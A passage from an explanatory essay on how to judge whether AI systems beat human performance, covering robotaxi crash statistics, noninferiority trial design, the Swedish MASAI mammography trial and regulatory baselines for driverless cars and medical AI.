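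None of the studies described here both includes all three groups and measures patient outcomes, and it is unclear whether anyone has started a trial that does. Microsoft's planned study in Boston will use real patients, but they will all receive standard care, so it can compare only recommendations. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) has a design that would partly fix this problem. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an AI. On-site physicians then assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. If the AI also wrote plans on its own, such a study could compare all three configurations at moderate cost, with blinded graders who could see the patient.

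Companies already offer medical chatbots. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes Doctronic, which has one chatbot that renews prescriptions and another that discusses symptoms and suggests diagnoses. A state that permits such a service could first offer it to a random half of the patients who apply. Comparing their health with that of the other half would show whether the service was better than the care people already had. Testing Emanuel's claim would require another group of patients, treated by a doctor using the same AI.

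## Driving: comparing rare and severe errors

A trial of medical AI can recruit sicker patients so that deaths and emergencies happen often enough to measure, but nobody can do the equivalent on public roads. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about one per 92 million miles. A company could therefore run driverless taxis for years without a death even if they were more dangerous than human drivers.

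### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and the deaths happen independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on the death rate is the value of r at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Under the *zero-event rule*, the fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one death is about 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven.

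It usually takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. The last column below gives the mileage needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match people | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
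| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not do enough test driving before selling their cars to prove them safe, at least with respect to deaths. Large improvements are easier to detect. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it.

### When minor crashes predict fatal ones

Researchers get answers sooner by counting injuries and crashes instead of deaths, but these counts are a good guide to deaths only if crashes are about equally likely to kill whether a person or a machine is driving. If a robotaxi had 80% fewer injury crashes than people but each was five times as likely to be fatal, it would be in as many fatal crashes as people are.

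A crash could be more or less likely to be severe when an AI is driving than when a person is. A car that brakes for shadows will often get hit from behind at low speed, which adds many minor crashes and few deaths. A car that never has minor collisions but fails to recognise someone lying in the road would have an excellent record until it killed somebody. Researchers can check whether the AI's advantage over human drivers holds for increasingly serious crashes.

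### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most data. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

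| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The advantage is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which is encouraging. Three crashes is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval still runs from a reduction of about 85% to one of 99%.

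The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers seem to have caused most of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

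In three of the cities, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, so its page shows "100% fewer" for each. Applying the zero-event rule shows how different those three results are.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 158% |

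The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement, but the Atlanta record is consistent with the cars having 50% more serious crashes than people do.

### Matching the miles and the definitions

Crash rates differ so much between roads that a comparison needs *exposure matching*, which means comparing crash rates for driving in similar places and conditions. Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. Suppose robotaxis do four fifths of their driving in the centre and have four injury crashes per million miles. Their rate is 43% higher than the human average, but 23% lower than the 5.2 that people would have if they divided their driving in the same way.

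Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark rate varies between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor substitute.

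Crash rates for people and for Waymo also have to count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's cars usually collide with other people's cars, so the fair comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes for people but vehicles for Waymo would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

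People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the reported number by about 1.5. The true share may be different in these cities, but even without the correction, Waymo would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than people. The figure for serious injuries doesn't include this correction.

Some differences remain. Waymo can't match human and robotaxi miles by time of day because the official mileage estimates don't show when people drive. None of its five cities gets much snow. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, with nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury count even if the car drives no better. But Waymo's advantage is just as large for crashes that set off airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is inside.

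### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), matched the definitions in another way. During the study period, 2021 to 2024, companies had to tell the federal government about even tiny scrapes involving automated cars, which a human driver would seldom report. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

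They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The choice of which crashes to count makes an enormous difference:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people's 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
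| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. But anyone who divides the federal crash reports by Waymo's mileage will get a similar result.

The judgements were subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the accounts. But the researchers included the "maybe" cases, which makes Waymo look worse. According to the federal data, police were involved in only 42% of those cases, compared with 68% of the "yes" cases.

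Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

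Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the difference may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Another likely reason is that Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding places. The human rate of injury crashes in this study is 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo's own human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times as high. Waymo had fewer injury crashes by either measure, by 76% or 90%, but the size of the reduction depends on which streets the human drivers were using.

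Across all the cities, the two sources show nearly the same percentage reduction in injury crashes, although their rates differ. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, so Waymo's rate was 81% lower. Waymo reports rates of 0.67 and 3.77, an 82% reduction. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of adjusting for unreported crashes. However, the sources aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

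### The fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. By the zero-event rule, the cars' true rate could still be as high as six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The rate for human-driven vehicles in the same areas was 2.2. (This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 deaths partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile.) The study therefore couldn't rule out that the cars were nearly three times as likely per mile as human-driven vehicles to be in a fatal crash.

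Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but public reports describe at least three involving its driverless cars:

- In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, according to the website Humanoid Liability.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. Understanding AI reports that the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. Waymo's report to the government, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the time as 1:21 and the weather as clear.
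- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

In each case, someone else seems to have started the crash. That matters for blame, but the comparison should still include these crashes because the human figures also include drivers hit by someone else.

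The first two fall within Waymo's 271 million miles. At 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six over that distance. If six is the right expectation, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record on deaths therefore suggests an improvement but falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one fatal crash missing from the public reports would weaken the evidence considerably.

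It would be a mistake to apply the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's count, whereas only about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. With only three crashes, the difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, more common crashes would be a poor guide to deaths.

In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. He is still right about deaths. For injuries, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets of the cities where it operates.

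### Drivers with automatic brakes

The comparisons so far are between AI alone and everyone who drives, in cars of all ages. (Waymo's cars aren't entirely alone, since they can ask remote staff for information in confusing situations.) But many people now drive with help from AI, in cars that brake automatically or warn them when they drift out of a lane. According to Waymo's page, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

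The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has compared robotaxis with newer cars. The study covered 25.3 million driverless miles and counted liability claims, which are claims that other people make for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
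|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of recent cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The figures imply that drivers of the recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. This improvement closes very little of the gap with Waymo.

Liability claims don't depend on what people tell the police, but they measure something slightly different from crashes. A driver who hits a stationary Waymo normally has to pay for the damage, so Waymo gets no claim. This probably makes the robotaxis look better than a count of all their crashes would. That is reasonable for an insurer deciding what to charge, but less so for a passenger, who can be hurt whoever is to blame.

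The study doesn't isolate the effect of the driver aids, because not every car from those years had all of them, some drivers switch them off, and people who buy new cars may drive differently from people who buy old ones. The cars are also five to eight years old now. A comparison with the latest models would be less favorable to Waymo, but the aids would have to become several times as effective to close the gap.

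An early result from the same research shows that having no injury claims over a limited distance doesn't mean the risk is zero. Waymo had none after 3.8 million miles, and its page still says its cars "completely eliminated" them over that distance. By 25.3 million miles, the reduction in injury claims was 92%.

### Which baseline fits whom

A passenger should compare a robotaxi with however they would otherwise travel. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Streetsblog USA complains that this makes the average driver too low a standard, and for a sober passenger with a new car the complaint is fair. If that passenger has half the average rate of injury crashes as a driver, Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 64%. It disappears only for someone whose rate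 is below 18% of the average. Few people could manage that, because even excellent drivers get hit by bad ones.

The average driver is too high a standard for someone who would otherwise drive home after several drinks. If a passenger would otherwise take an ordinary taxi, the right baseline is a taxi driver, but Waymo says there are no public data for calculating the crash rates of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across all these outcomes. Passengers who would otherwise take a train need a different baseline.

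A city cares about total harm, which depends on how much extra traffic robotaxis create. Each million miles that Waymo drives brings 0.67 injury crashes, and each million miles of ordinary driving that it replaces removes 3.77, so the total falls only if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace human driving. Trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or on foot count as extra, and so do most miles without a passenger. Growth in overall driving is the wrong test, because if nine tenths of Waymo's miles were extra, its service would add to injuries even while total traffic had barely grown. Waymo uses that test on its page, where it says that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes.

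We can't yet tell from city-wide death totals whether robotaxis help. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that San Francisco had 26 crash deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But by Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo drove only about one in every 3,700 miles driven on the Phoenix area's ordinary streets that year, so even a perfect fleet of that size would have made no visible difference. In San Francisco, chance alone can easily move a yearly total of 26 by five in either direction.

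A regulator has to think further ahead, because a permit lasts for years and human driving changes in the meantime. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better car design. A regulator that can require automatic braking in every new car should compare robotaxis with cars that have it, since people will drive those cars if the regulator refuses the permit.

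The regulator might also want to compare robotaxis with a good driver, such as the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo uses a similar standard in simulations, a driver who is sober and looking at the danger. It also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and nobody can check them against a real crash rate for attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles people drive while paying attention.

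### Harm that crash counts miss

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got around it but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

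Waymo's safety comparison leaves out the crash because nothing touched the Waymo. This is reasonable, since police records don't list a human-driven car that causes a crash without being hit, and counting such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair. But the exclusion distorts the comparison unless robotaxis cause these crashes about as often as people do. They may not, since most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found in Waymo's driving involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Two of the 78 crashes it reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo. Adding a few such cases to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would hardly change the 82% figure, but similar crashes on freeways could be much more severe.

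Crash counts also leave out what happens after the impact. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A human driver would surely have moved the car. Two years earlier in San Francisco, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise moved when it should have stayed still. Another vehicle had thrown a woman into its path, and the Cruise car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road.

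A stopped robotaxi can do harm without crashing. The Verge Today's *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency* lists blocked ambulances among the problems with driverless cars. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrived four minutes late, the death won't appear in any crash database. To measure this harm, a city would have to record every delay in its emergency services' logs, note whether a robotaxi or a human driver caused it, and divide each group's total by the miles it drove. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the delays are only a nuisance or offset part of the benefit.

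The greatest danger may be a *common-cause error*, one fault that makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, China, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The zero-event rule assumes that deaths happen independently, as they mostly do when millions of people make separate mistakes. A hundred million safe miles are therefore much weaker evidence about the chance that one bad update will stop every car in a city at rush hour.

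### Whose record it is

Waymo's results are not a good reason to trust another company's driverless cars. Cruise ran driverless cars on some of the same San Francisco streets, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives early crash rates for both companies. Waymo had about 14 crashes of any size per million miles, while Cruise had 59 in its pilot and 64 after that. Cruise had only 44 crashes in total, but a gap of more than four to one is too large to be due to chance. Cruise's crashes were also more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of them might have been worth reporting to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's.

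Even Waymo's own record may not apply to new conditions. Its comparison covers no freeways or snowy cities, and it combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The fleet's growth helps a little, because recent miles dominate the total. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so it drove about 50 million in the next three months, as many as the IIHS study covered in four years. At that pace, it could soon compare separate versions on injury crashes, though not on deaths.

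Other companies disclose much less. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts the descriptions of its crashes. Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. In the United States, companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them.

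## How much better a new system must be

Even if every company published its crashes and mileage, a regulator would still have to decide how much safer than human drivers a driverless car must be. It could choose from at least five tests. The table applies them to a made-up example in which the current method makes errors in 5% of cases.

| Test | What the new system has to show | Error rate that passes |
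|---|---|---|
| Noninferiority | It is not worse by more than a margin, here 1 percentage point | Below 6% |
| Equivalence | It is neither worse nor better by more than the margin | 4% to 6% |
| Superiority on average | It makes fewer errors overall | Below 5% |
| Superiority for every group | It makes fewer errors in each affected group | Below the incumbent's rate in each group |
| Superiority by a multiple | It makes fewer errors by a set factor, here five | Below 1% |

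No trial can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers test for equivalence, which means the difference is within a set margin in either direction. This test suits a copy of a drug, which should be neither stronger nor weaker than the original. It is a poor fit for software that reads scans, because a system with an error rate of 3% would fail if the rate it was compared with were much higher.

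Requiring proof of an improvement in every group would block most good systems. Suppose a system is better for all ten groups of patients, and the trial has an 80% chance of showing this for each group. The chance of showing it for all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A more workable rule is to require an improvement on average, plus good evidence that no group does worse by more than a set margin.

### How a noninferiority trial works

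A health service may be happy with a system that is only as accurate as its doctors if the system is cheaper or frees the doctors for other work. A noninferiority trial checks that accuracy doesn't suffer by more than the service can tolerate:

1. Before the trial, the researchers choose which errors to count and set the *noninferiority margin*, the largest shortfall they will tolerate.
2. They start by assuming that the new system is worse by at least that margin, and the trial has to disprove it. (An ordinary trial starts by assuming that there is no difference.)
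3. They assign cases to the two configurations at random, count the errors, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the error rates.
4. If the whole interval is below the margin, the new system is noninferior. If the whole interval is also below zero, the new system is superior.

The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the error rate of both configurations. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a system that is worse by exactly the margin. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as the incumbent. With an error rate of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, each group needs about 7,450 cases. Halving the margin would quadruple that to about 29,800.

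A better system can pass with fewer cases. If its true error rate is 4.5%, showing that it is noninferior takes about 3,150 cases in each group, while showing that it is superior takes about 28,400, nine times as many. A regulator that insists on proof of a small improvement therefore needs a far more expensive trial of the same system.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two methods are equally good, though researchers often report it and readers take it that way. Three invented trials show why this reading is wrong.

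| Cases in each group | Incumbent's errors | New system's errors | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 35 | +2.0 (−0.9 to 4.9) | No | No |
| 7,450 | 373 | 388 | +0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,750 | +0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Yes, worse | Yes |

The first trial found no significant difference only because it was small, and the new system's error rate could be almost double the incumbent's. In the third trial, the new system is definitely worse but passes because the difference is smaller than the margin. A margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 100 extra errors in every 10,000 cases, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the service gets in return.

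A noninferiority trial is also easier to pass when it is run carelessly. If some doctors in the group without AI secretly consult a chatbot, the two groups become more alike, and the trial may miss harm caused by the new system. In a superiority trial, the same mistake would make it harder to show that the new system is better.

Successive noninferior systems can also get gradually worse if each one becomes the baseline for the next. In trials with 50,000 cases per group, a system whose true error rate is half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's passes more than nine times out of ten. Ten such replacements would take the error rate from 5% to 10%, even though each system was judged noninferior to the one before. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each new system with the original baseline or by setting one total margin for the whole series.

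### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest randomised trial of AI in medicine, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), was a noninferiority trial. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading by radiologists or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for the higher scores, marks on suspicious areas.

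The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. They say they weighed interval cancers against the work of reading scans, which AI support cut by about 44%. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Whether nearly halving the reading justifies that increase is a value judgment that statistics can't settle, and someone who gave more weight to interval cancers would have chosen a smaller margin.

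The trial also had an absolute minimum for cancer detection. It could have stopped early if AI-supported reading had found only three cancers per 1,000 women, against about five in ordinary screening. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*:

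| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below the margin of 1.20, AI-supported reading was noninferior. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading was superior on this outcome. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the absolute difference, from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

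AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, and by a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women to give the trial at least 80% power. But with so few interval cancers, a method exactly as good as double reading would have passed only about one time in four. For an 80% chance, the trial would have needed around 270,000 women in each group. AI-supported reading passed because it did somewhat better than double reading in this trial, which could be due to either skill or luck.

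The increase in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant but hard to interpret. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within the follow-up period. Some were probably dangerous cancers that AI found a round early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused harm, and the women who had them would be treated unnecessarily. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial didn't measure deaths, so it can't confirm this.

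Even so, this is very good evidence for adopting the Swedish method in a service that already uses double reading. Radiologists did about half as much reading, raised no more false alarms, and probably missed no more cancers that mattered. The evidence is weaker for other hospitals, because all the reading was done at one centre, by mostly experienced radiologists using one version of the software.

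Software changes quickly, so running a new trial of this size for each version would be impractical. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would help prevent the gradual decline described above, since every version would be tested on the same scans and against the same baseline. But these tests wouldn't show how radiologists respond to a new version's scores.

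### Which baseline the rules name

Laws and policies seldom set a numerical margin, and some don't specify a baseline. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two baselines. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

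A self-driving car can meet one of these aims and fail the other. Suppose average drivers have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and careful, competent drivers have 250. A car with 300 would make the roads safer wherever it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than careful ones. A car with 240 would be safer than both, but if only half its miles replaced miles driven by average drivers, every 100 million miles it drove would add 240 crashes and remove 200.

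The Department for Transport published draft principles in June, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The department chose the first, and its draft requires safety "equivalent" to that standard, although the Act would allow a higher requirement. It argues that careful drivers are already safer than average, and that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured.

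The draft has no numerical target. The department reasons that British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a car meets one, and that crash figures will be available only after the decision to authorise it. Examiners would instead judge behaviour, such as how the car anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. This is a sensible way to screen cars before they have a crash record. But a car could behave like a careful driver throughout its tests and still have a rare fault that no careful driver has, so the yearly monitoring the Act requires matters more than the draft's brief treatment suggests. The draft also has a principle against any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group of road users, which is close to the workable version of the group test.

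The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved similar rules in June 2026. They require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force for countries in the main treaty on vehicle approval. A United Nations notice (2026) gave them six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth do.

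The UN rules leave it to the manufacturer to define the competent driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of the draft guidance, the driver is a "general concept", and companies can use crash data, a model of a reference driver, or a list of good behaviours, with no approach presumed better. This flexibility lets a company choose the definition its car is most likely to satisfy. For one kind of system, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of the competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

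In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a simpler test, that the state should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. It called this "a positive balance of risks". The baseline is human driving in general, so a car somewhat better than the average driver could pass. The commission also wrote that the remaining unavoidable risks should not keep such cars off the road. But it did not treat lives as interchangeable, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who had no part in them.

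In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, asks for criteria stricter than current safety performance, as measured by recent crashes in the same area and kind of service. It warns that using decades-old national averages could allow vehicles that make the roads more dangerous. Its objection to old averages is a good one wherever the baseline is improving, and a regulator could accept it without also requiring vehicles to be safer by a fixed multiple.

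In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (the predicate). The product is therefore compared with an older device, not with the doctor who would otherwise do the work. For some software that helps radiologists, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks for a study of how well people read scans with and without it, but the legal test is still equivalence to the older device.

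Clearance can cause the same gradual decline as successive noninferiority trials, because each cleared device can serve as a predicate for others. The first device in a chain of predicates may also be weak. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine objected in 2011 that many chains begin with devices sold before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed for safety and effectiveness. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, criticises American regulators for relying mainly on "low-bar clearance instead of formal approval".

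A new kind of device with no predicate has to be judged another way. Software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, for example, was tested against targets that the researchers had fixed in advance with the FDA. In a trial with 900 people, it met them, catching 87.2% of cases and correctly clearing 90.7% of people without the disease. A fixed target doesn't drift, but meeting it doesn't show whether the software does better than an eye doctor, or whether it improves on the missed appointments it was meant to replace.

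The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes developers state how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't specify what to compare that accuracy with. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

| Rule | Baseline | Requirement |
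|---|---|---|
| British Act | Careful and competent drivers; roads without the vehicles | At least as safe; safer |
| Draft UN regulation | Competent and careful driver, as the manufacturer defines it | At least as safe, with no unreasonable risk |
| German ethics commission | Human driving in general | Less harm |
| US 510(k) clearance | An earlier device | As safe and effective |
| EU AI Act | None | "Appropriate" accuracy |

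### Rules that require a person

Some rules require a particular configuration regardless of how it compares with the others. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

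Such rules can also determine what researchers test. MASAI had no group in which AI read scans alone, and Lång and colleagues give legal requirements as one reason for leaving the final decision to radiologists. Their data still give some idea of the reading time and false positives that come with using human readers. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists read all those scans and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 scans. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. The radiologists also recalled 253 women in this group who turned out not to have cancer, some because they had reported symptoms.

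A service might decide that finding six cancers justifies 600 hours and 253 false alarms, or it might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere. If a law requires a radiologist to read every scan, services can't make that choice themselves.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies help governments justify algorithms they should not be using, because a human overseer makes a system look safe. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it.

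Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all, show with evidence, rather than assume, that the planned human oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review. A weakness is that the burden applies only to the new system. If the agency can't meet it, caseworkers keep deciding alone, and nobody has to show that they decide well.

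Supporters of required review have three good arguments, though each supports a somewhat different rule.

One is accountability. *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts a clinician's decision, for which an identified, licensed person is responsible, with an algorithm's, for which responsibility is spread among developers, hospitals and users. But as with laboratory results, a law could hold the hospital responsible, rather than a reviewer who has two minutes per case and no say in which software the hospital buys.

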